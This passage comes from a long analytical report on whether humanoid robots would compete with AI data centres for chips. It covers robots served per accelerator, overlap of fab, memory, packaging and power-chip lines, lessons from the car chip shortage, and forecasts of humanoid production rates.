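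Tests so far have found much lower numbers of robots per chip, from about 4 to 20. In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) used one Nvidia L40S to run ten real robot arms that sorted Lego bricks. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that each made two calls a second, and found that one RTX 6000 Pro could serve about 20 of them. It answered at least 98% of calls within the time a Jetson Thor on board the robot would have taken.

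The lowest figures for k, the number of robots per accelerator, come from more demanding work. In the ROSA tests, Jiang and colleagues gave each simulated robot an action model, a planner, a safety checker and a monitor that determined whether the task was finished. Eight H200 accelerators served 32 robots with 99.9% of the action calls on time, or 64 robots with 97% on time, so k was between 4 and 8.

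The software was also far from the theoretical limit. With 64 robots, each H200 running the action model completed about 20 calls a second. For a model of about the same size, the calculated limit on the closely related H100 is 162 calls a second. This gap makes a k of 100 plausible for small models. For robots that work most of the day, a k of 1,000 would need much faster accelerators or far fewer calls.

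### Why batching helps less than it does for chatbots

An accelerator can often process several requests together, which is called batching. A chatbot writes its answer one piece of a word at a time, and the accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory for each piece. If it answers several users at once, it can use each reading for all of them, so the extra users add little time.

Batching requests from several robots helps action models less. *Analysis of Multi-Client Inference Techniques for Vision-Language-Action Models* (de Lasa, Mofayezi and colleagues, 2026) found that the part of the model that interprets camera images keeps the processor busy even with a single robot. Each call brings new images, so the accelerator can't reuse much of its earlier work. Only the smaller part that produces the movements gains much from batching.

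*Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) measured how much faster an older accelerator, the A100, processes requests in a batch. With a small language model that can act as a planner, four requests ran 3.6 times as fast together as one after another. With an action model, they ran only 1.6 times as fast. Large batches make each robot wait longer, which matters more when it is picking bricks off a moving turntable than when the bricks lie still.

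Most of the sharing comes from robots taking turns. While one robot carries out a chunk of movements, the accelerator is free to serve another. De Lasa and colleagues found that a single robot left the accelerator idle over 80% of the time, which is enough for roughly 5 to 10 robots to share it.

Some newer models, called world action models, would use up this spare time. They predict a video of what the robot will see and the movements it should make. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports cutting the time per call for one of them, DreamZero, from 5.7 seconds to 150 milliseconds. Pohland and colleagues note that DreamZero needs two of Nvidia's GB200 chips to answer in under a second. A robot that called it continuously would occupy both, so k would be 0.5, and 10 million such robots would need 20 million accelerators. This is an extreme case, because nobody would build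 such a fleet before reducing the computing the model needs. *Motubrain* (2026) describes another world action model that already runs 11 times a second on remote processors.

### Training is a shared cost

Running a trained model is called inference, and the computing it takes grows with the number of robots. Training works differently, because a company can copy the finished model to every robot it sells. If training and research keep T accelerators busy, the total is:

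accelerators = N/k + T

Robot models have so far needed little computing to train compared with other AI models. Epoch AI found that the largest models for handling objects typically used about 1% as much as frontier models in other fields. It estimates that training Figure's Helix took 8.8 × 10²² operations. Assuming an H100 accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, seven of them could do this in a year.

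Figure says it wants to scale Helix up by 1,000 times or more. If that means 1,000 times the computing, each training run would take 7,000 accelerators for a year. Experiments and failed attempts would require more computing. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing at all three AI companies it examined. Multiplying by five to allow for this gives a very rough T of 35,000.

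| Fleet | Accelerators for inference (k = 100) | Accelerators for training | Total per 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 35,000 | 45 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 35,000 | 13.5 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 35,000 | 10 |

Training therefore accounts for most of the computing for a small fleet and very little of it for a very large one. This assumes that one company trains one model for everybody. Ten rival companies would need ten times as much computing for training, and a company with a billion robots would probably do more training than a company with a million. Even so, the training computing, T, would have to grow almost 300-fold to match the inference for a billion robots.

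### Robots as customers for accelerators

Two products are complements if selling more of one increases demand for the other, as with cars and petrol. Remote computing makes robots and accelerators partly complementary, although they still compete for factory capacity. A robot that depends on a data centre is worth little without an accelerator to serve it, so a robot maker that outbid data centres for every memory chip would make its own robots less valuable. Demand for accelerators depends less on robots, because accelerator makers have plenty of other customers.

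Remote computing also moves demand from LPDDR to HBM and advanced packaging, which could relieve one shortage and worsen another. It may not save much memory overall. Adamopoulos and colleagues write that the action models in their tests need only about 10 GB each, so moving one off the robot frees much less LPDDR than the 96 GB that Tesla plans to install. At a k of 10, replacing those 10 GB would take 19 GB of HBM, and the two amounts are equal at a k of about 19. HBM also takes more wafer area per gigabyte, perhaps three times as much, which would raise the break-even point to nearly 60, higher than the tests have reached so far.

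The saving in processors is larger. A B100 has two logic dies of nearly the maximum size, but even if only 10 robots share it (k = 10), each robot's share is about 160 mm², compared with 410 mm² for an AI5.

Not every server would use HBM either. The L40S and the RTX 6000 Pro, which handled 10 and 20 robots in the tests above, have ordinary graphics memory and don't need CoWoS. Adamopoulos and colleagues put the price of an RTX 6000 Pro at about $16,000 and a Jetson Thor at $5,500, so one RTX 6000 Pro costs roughly a seventh as much as 20 Thors. A factory that only runs small action models might well choose cards like these. Large planners and world action models are more likely to need HBM.

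### Dropped connections and safety

Robots may do nearly all their computing on board, because networks fail and a heavy machine near people has to stay safe when they do. An experiment by Pohland and colleagues gives some support for this. Two robot arms, controlled by a model running on a small Nvidia workstation nearby, passed a roll of tape between them and put it in a box. They succeeded 80% of the time on a near-perfect network, but only 70% after the researchers added an irregular delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way. A faster accelerator brought the rate back to 80%.

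Sending the video was harder. Uncompressed video from three cameras needed about 100 megabits per second for each pair of arms, more than the 80 that Jiang and colleagues assume a 5G connection can upload. Compressing the video to 12 megabits per second or less made the arms fail more often. Tens of robots could therefore saturate a building's wireless network, and the problem would be worse on a construction site or in a house with bad Wi-Fi.

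Bansal and colleagues are more optimistic about network delay, finding that remote control stayed practical with delays of up to 50 milliseconds, about the time a message takes to cross the United States and return. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a robot would get faster answers from a server than from its own Jetson Thor unless the connection was very poor, such as over 4G or to a distant data centre. Jiang and colleagues work at Nvidia, which sells the chips for both robots and servers.

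Safety is a weaker reason to keep the large models on board. When the connection drops, the robot has to detect the loss and reach a safe state, but it doesn't have to finish its task. An arm can usually just stop. A humanoid needs more skill, because it has to keep its balance and perhaps put down a pan of hot oil, but Figure's balance controller has only 10 million weights. Safety checks can also add to remote computing. In the ROSA tests with 64 robots, two of the eight accelerators were used only to check whether the robots were working safely.

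Practice will probably vary by place. Factories and warehouses can install good networks and put a server in the building, so their robots could carry much less computing power. Robots in homes and outdoors will probably keep an action model on board and use a data centre for planning. Tesla's decision to put 96 GB of memory in AI5 suggests that the company expects to need a capable computer in every Optimus, even if Grok also directs the robot from a data centre. For robots like that, remote computing would add to the demand for chips without removing much computing hardware from the robot itself.

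## Which production lines robots and AI accelerators share

Most of the chips in a humanoid robot come from production lines that make nothing for AI accelerators. Its motors alone use about 550 small chips, compared with one or two processors and a few dozen memory dies in the whole robot. But the processors and memory are the hardest parts to make, and their manufacturers also supply data centres. The argument's second premise, that robots share production lines with AI hardware, is therefore true only of some parts. The third premise, that those lines are full, also needs checking for each kind of chip.

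A fab moves wafers for different products in batches between shared machines, and it can switch to a different chip by using a different set of reticles. Two chips share a production line if they are made with the same process in the same fab. A wafer used for one is unavailable for the other.

A manufacturer can convert other lines from one product to another by changing some of the machines, or it can expand one line into cleanroom space it had meant for another. Either change takes months or years, so a shortage spreads more slowly.

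If a robot part and an AI accelerator are made on separate lines, with no shared machines or cleanrooms, a boom in AI has no direct effect on the supply of the robot part. The manufacturer may still prefer to invest in whatever earns more. TSMC allocated 70 to 80% of its $60 to 64 billion capital budget for 2026 to advanced processes and about 10% to the specialised ones that many sensors and power chips use, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

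### Leading-edge logic

Until recently, accelerators used only a small part of the world's leading-edge capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took about 11% of it in both 2024 and 2025. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts the 2025 share at 12%, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 10% for 2025 and 7% for 2024.

Epoch AI estimates these numbers indirectly, by working out how many wafers TSMC makes from its revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI then allows for the tenth or so of capacity that belongs to other manufacturers, and compares the total with the wafers the accelerators needed. It also has to guess how long before an accelerator's sale its dies were made. One estimate for 2025 assumes 10 weeks and another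 16, which may explain part of the difference. In all the estimates, phones, laptops and other products took most of the output. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined.

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

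The two estimates measure different things, so the fivefold difference between them doesn't show that AI's use of leading-edge wafers grew that much in a year. Epoch AI counts only accelerators and divides by all wafers from 3 to 5 nm. SemiAnalysis also counts the general-purpose processors and network chips in AI data centres, and it divides by 3 nm wafers alone. AI chips have also moved to 3 nm. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use a process from TSMC's 5 nm family, but Rubin uses 3 nm, as do Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3.

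According to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026), TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 3 nm wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, or about 2 million a year. AI's 60% share is about 1.2 million. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for late 2025, TSMC also makes about 2.3 million 5 nm wafers a year, and other manufacturers bring the world total of leading-edge logic wafers to roughly 4.8 million. By this rough estimate, AI takes at least a quarter of the total, not counting the many Blackwell chips still made on 5 nm lines. That is more than double its share in 2025, though part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of chip.

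TSMC didn't expand in time for the AI boom. Chiam and colleagues point out that the boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's investment didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. The company now lacks the cleanroom space for more machines until new buildings are ready.

The 86% forecast for 2027 partly reflects phone makers moving to 2 nm by choice. AI hasn't displaced a phone maker that was leaving the 3 nm line anyway. But Chiam and colleagues think that the shortage is hastening the move and that companies staying on 3 nm probably won't get all the wafers they want.

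Later reports support the claim that these lines are full. Chen (2026) found in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that both processes were still in short supply in September. In October, TSMC said it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

TSMC made that forecast while Asian chip shares were falling over doubts about whether AI companies could keep paying for data centres, so it had a reason to sound confident. Customers' forecasts also overstate demand. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that each customer's forecast is honest, but that together they don't add up to the truth. He says TSMC now checks the progress of data centres itself to make sure its chips won't sit in a warehouse. The shortage is probably real, but its size depends on orders that some buyers may later cancel.

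### Where the robot processors come from

Nvidia's Jetson Thor and its Blackwell accelerators probably share a production line that AI uses heavily. Thor has the same Blackwell graphics design as the accelerators, and TSMC probably makes it on its 4 nm process. Epoch AI counts the accelerators that Nvidia sells as 4 nm in TSMC's 5 nm family.

Thor may not become easier to get as accelerators move from 5 nm to 3 nm, because TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm machines in Taiwan to 3 nm work. TSMC also shifts capacity between its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes.

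TSMC's revenue fits this account. The 5 nm family provided 37% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC (2025), and 28% a year later, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. Over the same period, the 3 nm share rose from 23% to 33%. Total revenue grew from $33.1 billion to $46.7 billion, so revenue from 5 nm grew by only about 7%, while revenue from 3 nm doubled. If 5 nm prices also rose, the number of 5 nm wafers may not have grown.

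Tesla's AI5 chip has two manufacturers, TSMC and Samsung. Jin (2026), in *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC*, reports that TSMC will make its version on 3 nm and that it will appear before Samsung's. AI5 would then compete with Rubin for TSMC's 3 nm capacity. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, reports that Samsung will make its 2 nm version at its fab in Taylor, Texas.

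Samsung's line is the best way for a robot maker to avoid TSMC's queue. Tesla and Samsung signed a contract worth about 22.7 trillion won in 2025, according to *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감* (황, 2026). Musk says that Samsung and TSMC are each investing tens of billions of dollars in Texas and Arizona to support Optimus and Tesla's robotaxis. If so, demand for robots is helping to fund some new capacity as well as competing for existing capacity.

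Samsung's advanced lines also have AI customers. 황 reports that its 4 nm lines are running close to full, and Chiam and colleagues say Samsung has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. IT之家's *称三星已完成特斯拉AI5芯片流片，将采用2nm工艺在得州工厂量产* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic may have its own AI chips made by Samsung. It also says people in the market believe that over 60% of Samsung's 2 nm dies now work. That is close to the 66% expected for AI5 under the earlier assumption of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, but the 60% may refer to a smaller chip, in which case a smaller share of AI5 dies would work.

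A single line could also switch from one use to another. 张 reports that TSMC is discussing whether it can use capacity at Terafab, the chip project Musk announced for Tesla and SpaceX, on the condition that TSMC runs the factory. A fab that a robot maker helped pay for might then make chips for TSMC's other customers.

Moving robot processors to a newer process won't keep them off AI accelerators' production lines for long, because accelerators are moving to 2 nm too. AMD's next accelerator uses 2 nm for its main computing dies. So the second premise holds firmly for processors, and the third at least for TSMC.

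### Memory

Robots and AI compete most directly for DRAM, since both use the same product from the same three companies. Jetson Thor uses LPDDR5X, a recent generation of low-power DRAM (LPDDR), and Nvidia says even its cheaper T3000 robot computer has 32 GB of it. AI servers used to have DDR5, a different form of DRAM, as the memory attached to their general-purpose processors, but Nvidia switched to LPDDR to save power.

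*Nvidia shift to smartphone-style memory could double server-memory prices by end-2026* (Baptista, November 2025) reports a warning from the research firm Counterpoint that Nvidia had become as large a buyer of LPDDR as a major phone maker, and that suppliers couldn't easily absorb the extra demand. The amount of LPDDR per server has gone up since then. Chiam and colleagues give 1,536 GB for each Vera, the general-purpose processor in Nvidia's newest servers, up from 512 GB for its predecessor, Grace.

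One Vera therefore has as much LPDDR as 16 robots with 96 GB each. Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 36 Veras and 72 Rubins, so it holds about 55,000 GB of LPDDR, enough for 576 of these robots. It has only about 21,000 GB of HBM, the better-known AI memory, so most of the rack's memory is the type that competes most directly with robots.

HBM is still made in many of the same factories as LPDDR. Its dies are DRAM, but they need extra area for the vertical connections that run through the stack, and one bad die can ruin the others in its stack. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to reach nearly four with HBM4, the generation in Rubin, and then rise further. A manufacturer can switch its cleanrooms and much of its equipment between LPDDR and HBM, though it can't turn a finished LPDDR wafer into HBM.

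The ratio changes the comparison between a robot and an accelerator. Rubin's 288 GB of HBM equals three robots' memory in gigabytes, but at a ratio of four it takes as much wafer capacity as 1,152 GB of ordinary DRAM. Adding Rubin's half share of a Vera's LPDDR, which is 768 GB, gives:

(288 × 4 + 768) / 96 = 20 robots

At a ratio of three the figure is 17, so the DRAM wafers used for one Rubin and its share of a Vera could instead supply memory for 17 to 20 humanoids.

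Chiam and colleagues calculate that 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026 equals nearly 80% of HBM demand, which implies that HBM is about 9% of all DRAM bits. If each HBM bit takes three times the wafer capacity of a bit of other DRAM, HBM uses 9 × 3 / (91 + 9 × 3), or about 23%, of DRAM wafers. With a ratio of four, it uses about 28%.

HBM's growth takes wafers from LPDDR only if memory makers choose to shift them, and in 2026 they have less reason to. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) finds that HBM sells for about the same price as conventional DRAM despite costing roughly three times as much to make. A manufacturer can therefore earn more from conventional DRAM, at least until it negotiates new HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues agree that the usual incentive to favor HBM has reversed, and both sources expect HBM prices to rise later.

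For now, the servers' demand for ordinary memory is probably the bigger threat to robots' chip supply. TechInsights says AI agents rely more on general-purpose processors, so servers are moving from about one for every four accelerators towards one for each. Every extra processor needs its own DDR5 or LPDDR5 memory.

These lines are almost certainly full. At TSMC's July investor call, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was about 68%. Margins like that normally mean buyers are competing for too little supply. Robots haven't caused the shortage. TechInsights says humanoids are still largely absent from forecasts of memory demand, so memory makers may not be building capacity for them.

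Flash storage probably belongs in the same category as LPDDR, because data centres also buy a lot of it. The terabyte or so of flash in a humanoid matters less than its DRAM, though, because a designer can cut storage more easily than working memory.

### Advanced packaging

AI accelerators use nearly all of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging that joins logic dies to HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 87% of it in 2025. Another Epoch analysis puts their share above 90%, and Epoch's explorer shows roughly 80 to 85% for most of the year. Their share was highest in the first quarter of 2025, at 99%.

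Robot processors probably don't need advanced packaging, because neither Jetson Thor nor AI5 has HBM. Photographs of AI5 show memory in separate packages around the processor, which is how LPDDR normally connects. Neither Nvidia nor Tesla seems to have described the packaging in detail, so this is an inference from the memory, though a fairly safe one. A future robot might need advanced packaging if its designers turned to HBM for much more bandwidth.

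Robot processors may still compete with accelerators for packaging materials. Even an ordinary processor package has a substrate, the small board beneath the chip, and many substrates use an insulating film called ABF between their layers of wiring. In 张's transcript of the October call, an analyst lists ABF, HBM and advanced packaging as possible limits on AI hardware. Each accelerator uses far more ABF than a robot's processor does because it needs an unusually large substrate.

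TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity during 2025. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described supply as tight but easing, with wafers now the main problem. By July, however, TSMC said packaging was tight enough to limit its customers' growth, and Chen still found a shortage in September. TSMC's statement is better evidence than the March assessment because it is more recent and comes from the company that runs the lines.

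TSMC's customers have alternatives for packaging. Chiam and colleagues note that companies such as ASE and Amkor can do some of the work, and that Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's rival method, EMIB. Wei welcomed the competition, because TSMC makes most of its money from wafers and can sell more of them if other companies do the packaging.

A CoWoS shortage could help robots a little. If Nvidia can't package more accelerators, it has less use for extra logic wafers and HBM, and some of the capacity to make them might become available for robot processors and LPDDR. Robots that depend on accelerators in a data centre would not benefit.

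### Sensors and microcontrollers

The chips that let a robot see and move mostly come from mature production lines that make no accelerators. These lines are also less busy. Wei said in July that demand for mature lines was "not that strong" except in a few areas, such as image sensors and power-management chips.

Every humanoid needs image sensors for its several cameras. TSMC is adding capacity for these sensors at its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, and is building a plant in Germany for car and industrial chips. Phones and cars use far more image sensors than data centres do, so demand from other products rather than from AI would cause any shortage.

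The supply outlook is even better for a motor's microcontroller and position sensor. These parts are made on different production lines from accelerators, and most are in areas where Wei sees weak demand. So the second premise is mostly false for them, and the third is currently false for many.

That could change if manufacturers neglect mature processes. 박 reports that TSMC plans to put most of its added capacity into advanced processes. But Wei says the company is increasing its mature capacity in the more valuable segments. Chinese foundries have also built a lot of mature capacity in recent years, although some Western robot makers may be unwilling or unable to use it.

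### Power chips for motors and data centres

Power chips are the one kind of mature chip that AI data centres use in large quantities. A data centre receives alternating current from the grid, converts it to direct current and then lowers the voltage in several steps. Many racks distribute power at around 50 volts, and further circuits reduce that to less than 1 volt at the accelerator, which may need over 1,000 amps. Each step uses power transistors, drivers and control chips, the same types of parts that run a robot's motor.

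The closest match is in power transistors for circuits at around 50 volts. A humanoid with a 48-volt battery needs transistors that can safely withstand perhaps 80 to 100 volts, and so does the circuit that takes power from a 48-volt server rack. The parts aren't always identical, because motor drives and power supplies switch at different speeds and have to survive different faults. But a manufacturer can often make both in the same fab with similar equipment, either on the same line or on lines that can be converted from one to the other.

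Data centres are already a much bigger market than robots. Infineon earned over €700 million from power chips for AI in its 2025 financial year, and in November 2025 it forecast about €1.5 billion for 2026. The company estimates that each humanoid needs $500 of chips, so it would have to supply about 3.5 million robots a year to earn €1.5 billion from them. AI still accounted for only around a tenth of Infineon's expected sales, so it had plenty of other capacity, used for cars and industrial equipment, that could in principle serve robots.

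Most motor transistors are made of silicon, and many companies can make them. The gallium nitride industry is smaller, and both robot makers and data-centre suppliers want its chips. TSMC announced in 2025 that it would stop making gallium nitride chips by 2027, which forced customers such as the American company Navitas to find another manufacturer. Robot makers that needed gallium nitride in every joint could therefore face real competition from data centres, but in most joints they can use silicon instead.

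Silicon carbide is a weaker source of conflict. It is most useful at several hundred volts or more, so it suits electric cars, fast chargers and the 800-volt power systems that Nvidia plans for its data centres from 2027. A 48-volt robot does not need it. Producers also built more silicon carbide capacity than electric cars required, and the American producer Wolfspeed filed for bankruptcy protection in June 2025.

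AI competes with robots for some power chips, especially those for circuits near 50 volts. Wei said power-management chips are an exception to the weak demand for mature-node chips, which suggests that supply is fairly tight. But power management is a broad category that includes chips for phones and laptops, so his remark doesn't show that motor transistors are scarce, and there is little evidence on those specifically.

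### How cheap chips stopped car production

A shortage of mature chips can do as much damage as a shortage of processors, as carmakers found between 2020 and 2023. When the pandemic closed their factories in early 2020, they cancelled chip orders, and foundries sold the capacity to makers of laptops, games consoles and other electronics. Car sales recovered faster than expected later that year, but the fabs were full. In early 2021 a winter storm shut chip factories in Texas, and a fire damaged a Japanese plant owned by Renesas, one of the largest makers of microcontrollers for cars.

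The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the chip shortage would cut production by 7.7 million vehicles that year and cost carmakers $210 billion in revenue. S&P Global Mobility, a research firm, later put the lost production at over 9.5 million vehicles in 2021 and another 3 million in 2022. The 2021 production losses amount to roughly a tenth of the world's normal output. They don't measure how many sales carmakers lost for good, since some buyers waited.

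Each missing vehicle represented about $27,000 of revenue, based on AlixPartners' figures. Many of the chips that held up production cost a few dollars or less. Carmakers would have paid ten times the price, but paying more couldn't quickly add capacity, and engineers usually can't swap one microcontroller for another without changing and retesting the software. In mid-2022, General Motors had about 95,000 nearly finished vehicles in storage, waiting for parts.

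A shortage of microcontrollers could also stop a robot maker's production, even if it had all the AI5 chips and LPDDR memory it wanted, because a humanoid can't walk without the microcontrollers in its knees. Cars still make up only about 4% of TSMC's revenue in 2026, and robots would start from a much smaller share, so a foundry would have little commercial reason to supply robot makers first.

A chip shortage may not interrupt robot production for long. Tesla rewrote its software in 2021 so that its cars could use different microcontrollers, and it delivered 87% more cars that year than in 2020. Other companies sold cars without features such as heated seats. A robot maker that designs its own electronics, as Tesla does, could prepare alternatives in advance. It could also store a year's supply of the cheapest parts, because even a full set of motor chips costs much less than the rest of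 the robot.

The car shortage also had little to do with accelerators. Consumer electronics took the capacity, and accidents worsened the shortage. Politics caused a second scare in late 2025, when the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia and China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Honda had to stop a car plant in Mexico because it lacked very simple chips. These cases show that a robot's supply isn't safe just because its chips come from separate production lines, but they give no reason to think AI would cause the interruption.

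The table shows the overlap and the state of supply for each type of chip in late 2026. The entries for power chips and Samsung's 2 nm line are the least certain.

| Chip or process | Use in robots | Use in AI data centres | Overlap | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 5 nm family | Jetson Thor | Blackwell accelerators | Same line | Probably tight, as machines move to 3 nm |
| TSMC 3 nm | AI5 | Rubin, TPU v7, Trainium3 | Same line | Very tight, and TSMC expects a worse shortage in 2027 |
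| Samsung 2 nm | AI5, AI6 | Tesla's clusters, perhaps other AI chips | Same line | Unclear while the Texas fab starts up |
| LPDDR | Main memory | Memory for Vera | Same line | Very tight |
| HBM | None on board | Accelerator memory | Convertible with LPDDR | Very tight |
| CoWoS | Probably none on board | Nearly all large accelerators | Separate | Tight |
| Image sensors | Cameras | Very little | Separate | Strong demand, with new capacity on the way |
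| Microcontrollers and position sensors | Motor control | Little | Mostly separate | Mostly adequate |
| Silicon power chips | Motors and battery | Power supplies | Same or convertible | Mixed, with power management fairly tight |
| Gallium nitride | Some joints | Power supplies | Same or convertible | Uncertain, from a small industry |
| Silicon carbide | Little or none | High-voltage power supplies | Separate | Plentiful in 2025 |

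## How much of world chip output a robot fleet would take

Robots and AI data centres use advanced processors and memory from many of the same production lines, most of which are full. The fourth premise, that a large fleet would take a large share of output, depends on how many robots factories can build in a year. Humanoids would take less than about 5% of the world's memory or advanced processors at any production rate that seems likely by 2030. Their share would become large at around 100 million humanoids a year.

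### Robots in use and robots built each year

A robot needs new chips when a factory builds it and when someone replaces its computer, but almost none in between. Demand for chips therefore follows the number of robots built each year, and estimating it from the number in use can exaggerate it several times over.

About 4.28 million industrial robots were in operation in 2023, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by SK hynix. But Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers build about 570,000 robotic arms a year, or 13% of the number in operation.

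Once a fleet stops growing, factories only have to replace the robots that wear out:

robots built per year = robots in use / lifetime in years

TSMC expects 650 million humanoids to be in use by 2050, according to a news report that TrendForce summarises. Replacing worn-out robots in that fleet would take 65 million new ones a year if each lasts ten years, or 130 million if each lasts five. If the fleet were still growing, factories would have to build more than that.

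Nobody knows how long a working humanoid will last, and its computer may go out of date before its body wears out. If the body lasts twelve years and the owner replaces the computer every four, the robot will use three sets of processors and memory.

### How fast humanoid production could grow

Denain and Rivière's April 2026 study for Epoch AI is the most careful public estimate of how quickly robot production could rise. They look at how fast production of other complicated goods grew after a sudden jump in demand, and check whether factories and parts suppliers could keep up with growing robot production.

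By one estimate, manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and production was doubling every six months. This trend is not a very reliable guide to future growth. Tiny numbers are easy to double, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

Other counts roughly agree with the starting point. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, up 210%, which also implies about 16,000 in 2025. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint had counted over 38,000 by the end of September.

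The counts for the first half of 2026 vary more. Counterpoint found 22,000, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry body's count of over 40,000 in China alone. The groups may define "humanoid" differently. The discrepancy makes no difference to the chip industry, because even 80,000 robots a year is a negligible number.

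Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Their comparison cases are mostly from wars. American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War reached the country and 2.8 a year afterwards, so the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 2.2. For Soviet tanks, it was multiplied by about 1.4. They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for robots.

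The range leaves out some of the paper's own cases. Synthetic rubber went from almost no growth to growing by a factor of 4.65 a year, while the growth factor for small drones in the Ukraine war rose only 1.2 times. Demand for robots that replace workers could also be larger than demand in any of these cases. But a robot company can't order other factories to switch production, as a wartime government can when it orders car factories to make tanks.

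To apply the range, they suppose that the jump in demand comes at the end of 2027, when factories are building 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months. Doubling every nine months is a factor of about 2.5 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 or 2.2 gives 3.5 or 5.5, and three years of growth at those rates gives:

200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million a year

200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million a year

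They round this to between 10 and 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

The second method gives lower numbers, partly because new factories take time to build. A robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with an unlimited budget, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant can take only six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

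The estimate of floor area per robot is quite uncertain. It is based on a 70,000-square-foot factory run by the American company Agility, which aims to make 10,000 robots there a year. Denain and Rivière assume the factory will reach 60% of that target, but it currently makes 500 a year at most. Car factories provide better support for the estimate, since they make about as many vehicles per square foot as it implies for robots.

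### The limit set by gears

Parts are the other constraint, and reducers are the scarcest. An electric motor spins fast with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Robots need precise reducers, because a loose gear in the shoulder makes the hand miss its target.

Denain and Rivière divide the yearly output of each type by the number in one basic humanoid:

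| Reducer | Made per year | Per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry weight | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, common in elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for tight spaces such as wrists | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Present output therefore limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer goes to humanoids. There are enough torque sensors and high-resolution encoders for 1.25 million. The calculation assumes simple hands. If dexterous hands added 44 strain wave gears to each robot, the present output of 12 million gears would be enough for only about 210,000 robots, and existing suppliers might not be able to make the gears small enough for fingers.

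Reducers are much easier to make than chips. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any special demand. They think a demand shock could raise output 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

According to one analysis of both factories and parts, a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Five to ten million a year is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need simple hands.

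The study mostly leaves out robots that build other robots, though it predicts they would speed up production after the first few waves. It also assumes that human managers and engineers run the expansion, so it doesn't cover factories planned by much more capable AI. Its tables of component limits don't include processors or memory, so the figures show how many robots the world could build if enough chips were available.

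Demand is also unlikely to jump if each robot costs as much as a house. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from a price of about $100,000 and assumes it falls 20% with each doubling of production, as happened with solar energy. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would bring the price to $100,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or roughly $11,000. Other industries have seen falls of 5% to 40% per doubling, which would give a price between $60,000 and $600. The $600 figure isn't believable, because the robot would need $500 of motor and sensor chips plus 96 GB of memory.

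### Memory for up to a billion humanoids a year

World output of DRAM isn't easy to find, but a calculation by Chiam and colleagues implies a figure. They estimate that if sales of consumer devices fell by half in 2026, 55,390 million gigabits of DRAM would become available, and that this is about 14% of the year's demand. Total demand is therefore:

55,390 million / 0.14 ≈ 396,000 million gigabits

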